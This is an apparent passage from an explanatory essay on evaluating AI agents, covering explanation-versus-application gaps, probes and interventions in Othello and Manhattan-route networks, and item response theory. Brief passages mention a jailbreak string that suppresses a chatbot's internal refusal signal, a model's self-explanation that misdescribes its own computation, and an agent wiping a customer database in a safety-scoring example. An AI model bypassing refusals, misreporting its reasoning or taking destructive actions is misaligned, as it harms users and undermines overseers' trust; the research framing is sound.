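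A more serious problem is that the generation tasks required more than understanding the concept. In one, the model had to construct a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where nobody can gain without someone else losing. A model may know what "Pareto-optimal" means and still fail to construct such a table. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task in game theory, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed every one on psychological biases. The researchers judged that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes, but they didn't give people the same tasks. The 40% therefore includes both failures to understand the concept and failures caused by the difficulty of carrying out the task.

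### Scoring the gap in an unsteady agent

Inconsistency alone can look like a gap between explaining and doing. Suppose an agent has grasped a rule but fails one attempt in ten at anything, including explaining it. After a correct explanation, it will still misapply the rule 10% of the time. An evaluator can allow for this by asking for the explanation twice:

gap = P(application fails | explanation right) − P(second explanation fails | first explanation right)

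For this agent, the gap is 10% − 10%, or zero. If it explained the rule correctly every time and misapplied it 30% of the time, the gap would be 30 points. Tasks that an agent could pass by guessing need a correction first:

(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

With this correction, 72.5% accuracy on yes-or-no questions becomes 0.45, which is 1 minus the 0.55 in the potemkin study.

Requiring an agent to pass several kinds of test lowers its score automatically, just as requiring several successful runs does. *PotARCin* (2026) accounts for this in a test based on ARC puzzles, in which the solver works out from a few examples how to turn one coloured grid into another. It tests each rule in five ways, including writing the rule as a program and applying it to a new grid. It then compares the drop in score across questions of different kinds with the drop across the same number of questions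 of one kind. Only a larger drop across the different kinds suggests that the agent can handle a rule in some ways but not others.

This compounding also affects how to interpret a result on polite insults. In *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers*, Kang, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested models on lines from a Chinese historical drama. Of these lines, 156 had at least two multiple-choice questions, such as what the speaker really meant and what a particular listener privately concluded. Kimi-K2.6 averaged 65.5% on the questions but answered all of a line's questions correctly for only 42.9% of the lines. Kang and colleagues conclude that models understand a scene coherently less often than their accuracy suggests.

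If each line had two questions and the answers were independent, a model that got 65.5% of questions right would get both right on 42.9% of lines (0.655²), which is also the actual figure. Squaring the average comes within a percentage point of the actual figure for four of the other six models. So getting one question right apparently did little to predict getting the other right, which is surprising if both answers came from the same understanding of the scene. The comparison is rough, because lines with three questions would lower the expected figure.

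These failures did not come from lacking a definition either. When Kang and colleagues added the textbook definition of mock politeness to the prompt, accuracy fell by 4.6 to 15.8 points in all three models tested. Adding an expert's comment on the particular line raised accuracy in one of them, Gemma-4-31B, from 65.7% to 85.2%.

### Does the agent accept its own examples?

An agent that misapplies a concept may have a stable misconception, or it may use the concept inconsistently. To distinguish these, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate session whether that output was an example of the concept. A model with a stable misconception should still classify its wrong examples as correct. On average, the models contradicted themselves in 11% of cases (0.22 on the doubled scale). GPT-4o did so in 32% and the reasoning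 model o3-mini in fewer than 2%.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) extended the idea to 491 concepts, twelve kinds of test and ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then tries to answer the new question. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 at accepting as valid the single examples they had produced, but only 0.60 at accepting their own lists of examples.

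Such tests take little effort because they need no answer key. But self-agreement is not evidence that the agent is right. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will accept all the haikus they write that way. An agent that tends to answer "yes" will also accept whatever it produced, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated this habit from real consistency. An evaluator should therefore include deliberate non-examples among the items the agent judges. Disagreement is more informative, because an agent that rejects its own example must have made a mistake either when producing it or when judging it.

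Mancoridis and Hitzig also found that models with higher self-agreement repeated more of a set of physician-confirmed medical mistakes, even after allowing for the models' scores on medical exam questions. This is a good reason not to use self-agreement as a substitute for accuracy, but weak evidence that consistency causes mistakes. The comparison used ten models, and leaving out one of the twelve tests weakened the relationship considerably. Within a single model, higher self-agreement on a concept did not noticeably go with more mistakes on it.

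### Knowing the rule and failing to carry it out

The widest recent gap between recognising a rule and following it comes from ICLWorld, the test in which agents learn invented rules from videos. After an agent had watched a video but before it acted, Liu and colleagues copied its session and asked the copy a multiple-choice question about the rule. The session that did the task never received the answer.

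GPT-6 Astra answered 98.0% of the questions about robot rules correctly (50 of 51) but completed only 19.6% of the matching runs (10 of 51). On computer tasks, it answered 97.3% of the questions correctly and completed 57.7% of the runs. A weaker model, GLM-5.3-Flash, answered all 51 robot questions correctly and completed three of the robot runs.

For the robot tasks, the evidence mostly points to weak execution. On 17 tasks that the researchers ran with both video and written rules, GPT-6 Astra succeeded three times with video and twice with written rules. If it had failed because it couldn't learn the rules from the videos, the written rules should have helped. It also gave up in 76% of its failed robot runs instead of declaring the task finished, so it usually seems to have noticed that something had gone wrong. In one run, it had to put four coloured blocks into a box in a set order.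 It chose the right block first, couldn't get it to settle into its cell, tried several times to pick it up again, and stopped.

However, a multiple-choice question is an easy test of knowledge, because the right rule is among the options. Asking the same questions of copies that hadn't seen the video would show how many an agent can answer by guessing. Asking the agent to state the rule in its own words would be a harder test.

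Clumsiness is a less convincing explanation on the computer tasks, because GPT-6 Astra can presumably click equally well under all three versions of the rules, yet it did far better under one than under the other two. At least 35 of its 38 failures under the two harder versions came after the separate copy had picked out the right rule. One possible explanation is that some rules take more work to apply. In Minesweeper, for example, finding the safe cell nearest the corner is easier than adding up the clues around every safe cell. Or the model may have recognised the rule and then gone back to what it would normally do, which in Queloz and Beckmann's terms would be a weak hold.

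In *V-ICAL Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer a way to locate such failures. They had models learn from videos in 37 simple environments, mostly games, and divided the work into four stages: learning the rules and strategies from the video, reading the current situation, planning, and issuing the chosen action. For each poor run by three of the models, a language model looked for the earliest stage with an error serious enough to matter. People who judged a sample of these runs without seeing the language model's labels agreed with 95% of them.

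Depending on the model, learning from the video was the earliest weak stage in 3% to 14% of all runs, reading the situation in 24% to 45%, planning in 22% to 41%, and issuing the action in under 2%. These labels are judgements about behaviour, so they don't establish what happened inside the models.

The models also learned and used the demonstrated rules 70% to 84% of the time, but the demonstrated strategies, such as when to move or which target to choose, only 14% to 32% of the time. A question that covers only the rule, like ICLWorld's, would miss most of the shortfall in strategy.

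An evaluator who finds that an agent knows a rule but doesn't follow it can state the rule in words, as after a failed transfer test, and then try three other things:

- Let the agent decide and have something else act. It could name the block and the cell while a reliable program moves the arm. If success rises, execution was the problem.
- Show the agent several finished results and ask which one follows the rule. If it chooses wrongly, it can't recognise the rule at work in that situation, even if it can name it.
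- Check whether the failures fit a different rule. A block dropped beside the correct cell suggests a slip, while four blocks placed neatly in the wrong order suggest that the agent was following some other rule.

### The agent's account of its own method

An agent's explanation of how it got an answer may not describe what it did. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced the internal steps one of the company's Claude models used to add 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the standard school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

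The method described is a correct way to add, and the model had presumably learned it from people's explanations, but the model had added the numbers differently. The children Siegler studied described their arithmetic more accurately, but he knew that only because he could compare their reports with their solution times.

Even so, stated rules can show things that scores don't. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave 480 simple ARC-style puzzles to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They asked each model for the output grid and the rule behind it, and judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the examples, or wrong.

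o3 got 75.6% of the outputs right when the grids were written as numbers and it could use a programming tool, compared with 73% for people who saw pictures. But o3 gave an unintended or wrong rule for about 27% of its right answers, compared with about 7% for people. In one puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the colours that appeared least often, sort their code numbers and take the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer.

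The comparison with people is imperfect. Colours have a numerical order only when written as numbers, and nobody has checked whether people given numbers would find the same shortcuts. The researchers also couldn't classify about 19% of the rules people gave with correct answers. Still, the examples show that a correct output can come with a rule that would fail on the next grid.

When the puzzles were shown as pictures, the grid scores instead understated how often the models found the intended rule, because in many cases a model found it but couldn't apply it. o3 produced the right grid for 29.2% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40.0%. Gemini's figures were 5.8% and 23.5%.

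Testing a model on more cases can expose a wrong rule without relying on the model's own explanation. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested mainly open-weight (publicly downloadable) models on 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The most accurate model got 63.5% of the grids right, but every model solved all ten grids in less than 24% of the puzzles. Slips probably account for part of the difference, so the evaluator still has to check whether the errors within a puzzle fit some other rule.

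Beger and colleagues argue that the stated rules are a reasonable guide to how the models reasoned, because the output followed from the rule in over 90% of the cases they examined. This is good evidence that the rules describe the outputs, but weaker evidence that the rules produced them. A model may find the answer some other way and then write a rule that fits it, just as an explanation about carrying the 1 fits an answer of 95 however the model did the sum. The rules also varied between attempts. When the researchers ran 48 puzzles three times each, a model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only 54% to 56% of the cases they could compare.

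### Written reasoning as evidence

The reasoning that a model writes before answering is better evidence of how it reached its answer than an explanation it gives afterwards, because the model can use that reasoning as it works. A long calculation may depend on written intermediate results, but a model can add 36 and 59 without them.

Leading models can now do a lot without extended reasoning, as GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3, so an evaluator can't conclude that a model lacks an idea just because the model never wrote it down. If the model does write the idea down and works it out correctly, it at least had the idea available, but it may not have used it, as in some of the failures on Humanity's First Exam.

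The most useful thing to do with a written account is to test its predictions. Suppose the office agent writes that it sends an invoice to Review because the amount is over $500. The evaluator can have the agent file 40 new invoices, including large and small ones from each supplier, and ask a person to file the same 40 using only that sentence. If the person and the agent agree on nearly all of them, the sentence describes the agent's behaviour well, even if the agent uses some other method internally.

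To find out whether the agent relies on its written reasoning, the evaluator can stop it partway, change "$800" to "$80" in that reasoning, and let it continue. If the agent now chooses Paid, it was using the written amount. If it still chooses Review, it may have decided before writing the amount, or it may have looked back at the invoice and corrected the amount. Removing the invoice from its input before it continues would distinguish between these two possibilities.

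## Looking inside the agent: probes and interventions

Changing "$800" to "$80" in the office agent's written reasoning shows whether the agent uses what it wrote. An evaluator with access to the network's internals can run a similar test on what the agent doesn't write down. The evaluator finds where the network represents the amount, changes it there, and checks whether the agent files the invoice differently.

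### Reading information from a network

As a network processes an input, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one piece of information from such a list. To look for the $500 rule, an evaluator would take four steps:

1. Run the network on a few thousand invoices and save one layer's activations for each.
2. Label each list 1 if the invoice was over $500 and 0 if it wasn't.
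3. Train the probe on most of the lists.
4. Test it on the rest, and repeat the process for the other layers.

The probe answers "over $500" when

w · h + b > 0

Here h is the list of activations, w gives a weight to each number in the list, and b is a constant. Training the probe adjusts only w and b and leaves the network unchanged.

A high score on the unseen invoices shows that the layer contains information about the amount, or about something correlated with it, that a weighted sum can extract. It doesn't show that the agent uses this information. The amount appears on every invoice, so some trace of it probably reaches the activations even if the agent sorts by supplier.

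### Did the probe learn the task by itself?

A probe can also score well by doing the work itself. If the activations identify each word in a sentence, a probe with enough capacity can memorise that "dog" is a noun, whether or not the network represents nouns at all. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They gave every word a random part of speech, so that "dog" might count as an adverb wherever it appeared, and trained a second probe to predict the random labels. The network can't have learned those labels, so the second probe has to memorise them. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

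selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tried several probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes were about equally accurate on the real task. But the one with 1,000 hidden units could memorise almost any labelling, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo.

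Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes individual words easier to identify, which helps a probe memorise.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that success on random labels can depend on the network as well as the probe. Activations that identify words very clearly make the random labels easier to learn too, which raises the control score. Low selectivity is therefore a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that the probe alone accounts for its accuracy on the real labels.

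A control is most useful when it preserves the particular shortcut that the evaluator is worried about. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which internal states from a model's reasoning would work when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state came. The control preserved this shortcut by shuffling the labels only among states from the same position. All 50 probes still beat their controls.

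The office agent needs a similar control. Suppose 90% of Acme's invoices and 10% of Birch's are over $500. A probe that reads only the supplier will be right 90% of the time. If the evaluator shuffles the labels among invoices from the same supplier, that probe will still score 90%, so its selectivity is zero. A probe that reads the amount will do better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

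### Changing the board inside an Othello network

To find out whether a network uses the information, researchers change that information and watch the output. The best-known early example is *Emergent World Representations* (2022), in which Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a network on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves, each game written as a list of squares. The network was never given a board or the rules, yet its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. It can't simply have memorised the games, because a second network, trained without the quarter of possible games that start with one of the four opening moves, still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

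The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares. A probe made from a small neural network misclassified only 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 26% when they applied the same kind of probe to a network with random weights.

The linear probes had failed because of their labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes work well if they classify discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white, because the network represents the board relative to the player about to move. A probe may therefore fail only because the evaluator chose the wrong labels.

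Li and colleagues picked a square, adjusted the activations until the probe's output for that square changed, and let the network finish its computation. They then compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If the change had no effect, the predictions would contain an average of 2.68 errors per position. After the intervention they contained 0.12. On 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Those boards can't have appeared in training, so this is strong evidence that the network works out legal moves from its internal board.

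*MetaOthello* (2026) lists similar internal representations in chess-playing networks and in language models, which represent places and times.

### Directions through Manhattan

The same methods have since reopened a dispute about whether a network that gives taxi directions has a map. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks on routes through Manhattan. Each route consisted of a starting point, a destination and then a list of compass directions. The training data included no map of the 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network learned from shortest routes, one from routes that were shortest after small random changes to the street lengths, and one from random walks.

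All three did very well on the usual measures. Their next turn was almost always legal, 96% to 99% of their complete routes were valid, and a linear probe could identify the taxi's current intersection at least 91% of the time. But a legal next turn is an easy target, since many intersections allow the same turns and even a guess may be legal. Vafa and colleagues therefore added harder tests:

- Two routes to one place. When two routes reach the same intersection with the same destination, exactly the same continuations are valid after both. The random-walk network treated such routes alike only about half the time, and the other two did so 10% of the time or less.
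- Forced detours. The researchers sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with the legal turn it rated lowest. When they did this at 75% of turns, the random-walk network completed a valid route 51% of the time and the others never did. Replacing just 1% of turns cut the shortest-route network's success from 99% to 66%.
- The implied map. They drew a map from 6,400 routes that the random-walk network had produced. It contained streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that would have to fly over others.

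Random mistakes alone could not explain the strange map. When the researchers added random mistakes to correct routes at the same rate as the network's own errors, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering Manhattan's street map. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding* (2024) presented the result in its headline as a finding about generative AI in general.

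### The map inside the network

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (September 2026) looked for the taxi's position in the random-walk network's activations. They averaged the activations over many visits to each intersection and subtracted the overall average, which left a characteristic pattern for each intersection. They then compared the activations from new rides with these patterns and took the closest match as the taxi's position. At the best layer, they could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy.

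This part was not very surprising, because the earlier probe had already read the position of this network's taxi 99% of the time. The interventions were more informative. In one test, the taxi stood at an intersection one move from its destination. The researchers subtracted the pattern for that intersection and added the pattern for another, from which the destination was also one move away but in a different direction. If the network used its encoded position, it should now choose the correct turn for the second intersection. It did in 93% of 200 cases, compared with none when they changed nothing and 8% when they used the patterns of random intersections.

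The researchers also looked for the streets by training a probe to predict which intersection a given turn would lead to. On starting intersections left out of its training, the probe was right 89.2% of the time, compared with 0.03% for a probe trained on shuffled answers. In a harder test, they inserted one intersection's pattern, supplied a turn, and checked which other pattern grew most. It was the correct next intersection's pattern for 76.6% of streets. The map is therefore good, though the researchers' description of it as "highly faithful" may be a little generous for the streets.

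A separate mechanism encodes the direction of the destination. When Beckmann and colleagues removed it, more than 99% of turns were still legal, but the network's success at reaching distant destinations fell from 94% to 23%. Removing a random part of the same size made no difference. The network's knowledge of the streets was therefore separate from its ability to head toward a destination.

### Why it still got lost

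Each layer of the network has 1,600 numbers to represent more than 4,500 intersections, so the patterns for different intersections overlap, and activating one partly activates others. This is usually harmless because the signal for the true position is much stronger. The most similar patterns also tend to belong to intersections that allow the same turns, so if the network confuses two of these intersections, its next turn is still legal.

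In training, a typical ride started nine moves from its destination, but in the test that produced the strange map, it started 32 moves away. On long rides, when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 from its destination, the position signal became weak and noise from other intersections could overwhelm it. Such states made up 0.1% of those in ordinary rides and 5.4% of those in the harder test, where they accounted for 57.4% of the illegal moves.

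Beckmann and colleagues produced the fault deliberately by weakening the signal and adding noise in rides that had been going well. When they cleared the noise just before an illegal move, the probability of illegal moves fell by 63% to 90%, depending on the kind of error.

They then reinforced the correct position after every move and reran all three original tests. The share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, the success rate with detours from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the score for treating equivalent routes alike from 0.52 to 0.69. The reinforcement removed about two thirds of the failures on ordinary long rides but only a quarter of those with detours. Because the experimenters supplied the true position from outside, the improvement shows that the network can use a clear position signal but doesn't show whether it could have produced one itself.

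### What each study got right

Vafa and colleagues were right about the two networks trained on shortest routes. The table combines their results with the later team's measurements.

| | Shortest routes | Altered shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe identifies the current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Valid routes with 75% forced detours | 0% | 0% | 51% |
| Intersections identified with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
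| Intersections for which moving the encoded position usually worked | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
| Next intersection read correctly by a probe | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |

The first two rows come from the 2024 study and the last three from Beckmann and colleagues. The shortest-route network found the true shortest path 97% of the time, although its map was poor at best. It had a working compass, which seems to have been enough to follow familiar kinds of routes.

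Probes can be misleading. In a separate experiment on the same network, a trained probe identified the network's position 92.3% of the time, compared with 53.9% for the simple averages, but the probe had found information that the network relied on less. When the researchers moved the encoded position using the probe's patterns, the next turn changed as predicted in 20.5% of cases, compared with 35.5% using the averages.

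On the random-walk network, the later study is more convincing. The 2024 control ruled out mistakes scattered at random, but the network's mistakes came in clusters, where it confused one intersection with another. A network with a good map can produce routes that seem to come from a bad one if it tracks its position poorly. The two-route test had a similar weakness. Beckmann and colleagues found that the network had placed the taxi at the correct intersection in all 146 pairs of routes they examined, including the 94 that failed. Its errors came later, on the way to the destination. Moving the destination farther away while keeping the two routes fixed lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.17.

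Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Vafa and colleagues say a network has recovered a map only if it accepts all valid routes and no others. The random-walk network fails that standard, whatever is inside it. Its grasp of the streets is fairly deep, but its hold weakens on long rides. The difference should matter to a developer, because more practice at long distances might fix a weak position signal without teaching the network a new map.

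Newer networks support this reading. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained a smaller network on random walks to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn. Beckmann and colleagues found that this network confused intersections on 0.24% of steps, compared with 1.52% for the original, although the researchers could read positions from both about equally well. The smaller network had also trained for longer, which may explain part of the difference.

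Vafa and his co-authors do not seem to have published a reply. They could reasonably point out that the main intervention tested only one turn next to the destination and that most of the detour failures remain after the repair.

### Four ways to fail with sound machinery

The taxi network had working machinery and applied it to the wrong place. Queloz and Beckmann list this as one of four ways in which sound machinery can fail to produce a right answer:

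- It stays dormant. A chatbot that normally refuses dangerous requests may comply when someone adds a particular string of text. Researchers found that such a string can suppress the internal signal that sets off a refusal, although the machinery for refusing is still there.
- The network applies it wrongly. The taxi network used the right map but lost its place on it.
- Other mechanisms outvote it. In one language model, Kim, Valentino and Freitas found a circuit, meaning a group of components that together carry out a procedure, that judges arguments by their logical form. Other components respond to whether the statements sound true. The model was therefore less likely to accept a valid argument that apples are institutions than a valid argument that they are fruits.
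- It runs short of computation. A network does a limited amount of work before each word it produces, and writing out intermediate steps gives it more. This may be why even a little reasoning made Gemini 3.6 Flash so much more consistent on Humanity's First Exam.

A model can contain components that do a task well even when other components outweigh them. In a study of models that had to balance brackets, Rai and colleagues amplified the reliable components and raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%. A tester who saw only the original score would have concluded that the models couldn't do the task at all.

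Suppose the office agent puts an $800 invoice from Birch in Paid. If a probe that normally reads the amount well reads "under $500", the agent probably misread the invoice. If the probe reads "over $500", the evaluator can strengthen that signal. If the agent then switches to Review, this suggests that something else had outweighed the rule. If the agent gets the invoice right when it has more room to reason, it had too little computation before. The hardest case is telling a rule the agent has learned but didn't activate from one it never learned, because neither is visible in the failed run. The evaluator has to find other invoices on which the rule is active, and then activate it artificially on this one.

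Venhoff and colleagues (2026) did something like this on a larger scale. They compared a base model with a version of it trained to reason at length. The reasoning model relied on a few kinds of step, such as planning, checking and backtracking, and the base model already contained the activity patterns for them. The researchers trained a simple classifier to choose the next kind of step and pushed the base model's activity towards the matching pattern. This closed most of the gap in performance, so the base model could already take the steps but couldn't choose when to take them.

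### Two faulty inferences

Queloz and Beckmann also warn against two ways of misreading what researchers find inside a network. The first is to infer a lack of understanding from an inactive circuit. A model may use one circuit for some cases of a task and another that works just as well for the rest, so finding the first circuit inactive doesn't show that the model fails to understand a case.

This happens even in small models. GPT-2 can complete "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". If researchers suppress one of the components that copy the name, others in later layers take over. So a component may have been producing the behavior even if removing it has no effect. Chen and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small set of connections that could perform a task alone, with a penalty for reusing connections from earlier searches. They found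 many such sets with little overlap. Three connections kept turning up, but the model could still perform the task when any one of them was removed.

The second faulty inference is that an agent lacks understanding if it uses a heuristic. Claude used two paths to add 36 and 59, and neither can do addition alone. One estimated the sum at about 92, and the other determined that it ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

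But some heuristics are just shortcuts. Eshuijs and colleagues trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable and found that it relied partly on actors' names. Replacing a name with one that usually appeared in the opposite kind of review often reversed the model's classification. To tell a useful heuristic from a harmful one, the evaluator can find cases where the heuristic alone would give the wrong answer and check whether the rest of the network corrects it.

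Taken too far, these warnings would make any claim of understanding impossible to refute. If neither an idle circuit nor a crude heuristic counts against the claim, a defender can always suppose that the understanding lies in a circuit nobody has found. Von Osten's supporters defended Hans in much the same way. Anyone who proposes such a circuit should have to find it, or at least predict new cases that the model will get right because of it.

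### Larger and closed models

The taxi network has 1.5 billion parameters and operates in a world with a known map, so researchers knew exactly what to look for and could check every answer. Nobody has a complete list of the possible states of an office agent's environment, and a probe finds only what someone thought to label.

Some methods do work on general language models. Feucht and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B, whose weights are public, answers questions such as which month comes eight months after June. The model turns June into 6, adds 8 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It does the addition with the same 28 neurons it uses for ordinary sums and for questions about weekdays or hours. Using one circuit for so many kinds of question is good evidence of a general method, and a reason to expect the model to succeed on sums it hasn't seen.

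In 2025, Anthropic researchers examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a medical question. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and asked which other symptom a doctor should ask about. Claude suggested visual disturbances, a sign of the pregnancy disorder preeclampsia. It might have learned only that these words tend to occur together. To check, the researchers built a simplified copy of the network's computation, with parts that are easier to interpret, and traced which parts activated which. The steps leading to the answer included a group of internal representations for preeclampsia. When the researchers suppressed that group, Claude suggested asking about decreased appetite instead, which fits a bile duct disorder also represented in its computation.

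This is the kind of evidence the doctor with the puzzling case would want, but it covers only one prompt. The simplified copy also only approximates the original, and what it misses goes into error terms that nobody can interpret. Claude 3.5 Haiku was one of Anthropic's smaller models even at the time, and much stronger ones have replaced it.

For the leading models of 2026, most of the evidence comes from their developers. Queloz and Beckmann report that the documents companies publish with new models increasingly describe internal features and show that changing them alters behaviour in predictable ways. But outsiders can't repeat these experiments on a model whose weights are secret, or run similar ones on its failures at other tasks. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say it is still unclear whether current methods can deal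 with the most serious failures that behavioural tests miss.

Queloz and Beckmann cite several recent studies suggesting that larger networks find general solutions more easily, partly because they have room to learn rare tasks that smaller ones neglect. A leading model is therefore more likely to contain sound mechanisms, but it may not use them on a given task.

An evaluator without access to the weights can still use ideas from work on open models. The taxi network lost track of its location when it had already travelled a long way and still had far to go. An agent that works through hundreds of steps might have the same weakness. The evaluator can test for it by giving the agent the same decision early and late in a job, and varying how much work remains.

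## Turning the results into a measure and a report

People usually want one figure for how good an agent is. If an agent is sometimes insightful and sometimes naive, the right figure depends on how they plan to use the agent. The five best models on Humanity's First Exam got 96% to 98% of single runs right. For the same runs, Kelly and colleagues also report that all five scored 100% when one success in 16 runs on a family was enough, and averaged 85.8% when all 16 had to succeed.

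### Which figure for which decision

The mean success rate suits work in which each mistake does little harm and the harm simply adds up. If an agent tags 90% of a photo library correctly, the library's owner gets about 900 correct tags per thousand photos, and it hardly matters which photos are mistagged.

For research help that a person will check, pass@k (the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds) is more useful, but the evaluator also needs to know how long checking takes. Suppose each attempt at a problem independently has a 40% chance of success. A researcher checks up to four attempts, stopping at the first correct one, and solves the problem by hand if all four fail. The chance that the agent provides a solution is 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%, and the researcher makes 2.2 checks on average. If a check takes 20 minutes and solving the problem by hand takes an hour, the agent saves about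 nine minutes per problem. If a check takes 30 minutes, using the agent takes 13 minutes longer than working by hand from the start. These figures assume that the researcher can recognise a wrong answer.

The right measure for unattended work is pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed, where k is the number of jobs the agent will do before anyone checks its work. If an agent has a 99% chance of filing each invoice correctly, and its errors are independent, it has a 13% chance of filing 200 invoices without a mistake.

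Some mistakes are also far worse than others. Rabanser and colleagues multiply the share of tasks in which an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of the violations, then subtract the result from 1 to get a safety score. An agent that wipes a customer database in 1% of its tasks would still score 0.99. Because averaging would hide such rare disasters, they leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a separate, hard constraint that any decline violates.

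An evaluator judging how dangerous an agent could be needs to know its best performance, because a person misusing it can keep trying and may need only one success. At a 2% success rate, 100 independent attempts give an 87% chance of at least one success. Even an agent that fails all 50 test runs could have a true success rate of nearly 6%. The evaluator should run these tests with the best harness and the most reasoning available, since a determined user would do the same.

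### Ability and difficulty on one scale

All these figures depend on how hard the tasks were. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, separates the agent's ability from the difficulty of the tasks by placing both on one scale:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the agent's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is the slope. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. The slope sets how quickly that chance changes as the gap between ability and difficulty grows. With a slope of 1, an agent with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on a task of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. With a slope of 3, those chances become 95% and 5%. *Dynamic Item Response Models* uses the simplest version, known as the Rasch model, in which the slope is always 1, and writes the difficulty as d.

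Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses curves like this to combine many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each benchmark, it fits a logistic curve that relates a model's position on the index to its expected score. On a benchmark with a steep curve, a slightly better model scores much higher, so models soon reach the top. A benchmark with a shallower curve can separate models over a wider range of the index.

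*A benchmark is a sensor* points out that a test with 1,000 questions of about the same difficulty measures abilities near that level precisely and others hardly at all. If the 1,000 questions vary widely in difficulty, the test covers a wide range of abilities, but less precisely at each level. An evaluator who only needs to know whether an agent is good enough for one job should put most of the questions near that job's difficulty.

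### What an uneven agent does to the fit

Suppose two agents each attempt 50 tasks, ten at each of five known difficulty levels. The table shows how many each agent solves and what the formula predicts for an agent with ability 0 and slope 1.

| | b = −2 | b = −1 | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 8.8 | 7.3 | 5.0 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 25 |
| Steady agent | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 25 |
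| Uneven agent | 6 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 25 |

If the evaluator fixes the slope at 1, both agents get an ability of exactly 0. Under the Rasch model, the only information the ability estimate uses from an agent's results is its total number of successes. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Models* gives this property as one reason for the model's special status. The property is convenient if the model fits, but here it makes an agent that fails easy tasks and solves hard ones look the same as an ordinary, middling agent.

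The evaluator can detect this by comparing the results with the predictions at each level. An agent that really had an ability of 0 and a slope of 1 would have about a 2% chance of solving six or fewer of the easiest tasks, and the same chance of solving four or more of the hardest. It would do both about once in 1,800 tests.

Fitting a separate slope for each agent also reveals the problem. The steady agent's slope is about 1, while the uneven agent's is about 0.08, which is almost flat. A flat curve makes the ability estimate nearly meaningless. If each agent solved two more tasks of difficulty 0, the steady agent's estimated ability would rise from 0 to about 0.2, and the uneven agent's would rise from 0 to about 2.

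A flat curve could mean that the agent succeeds at random, or that the difficulty scale doesn't match what the agent finds hard. If repeated runs show the uneven agent solving the same 25 tasks every time, the evaluator is using the wrong measure of difficulty.

### Difficult for whom?

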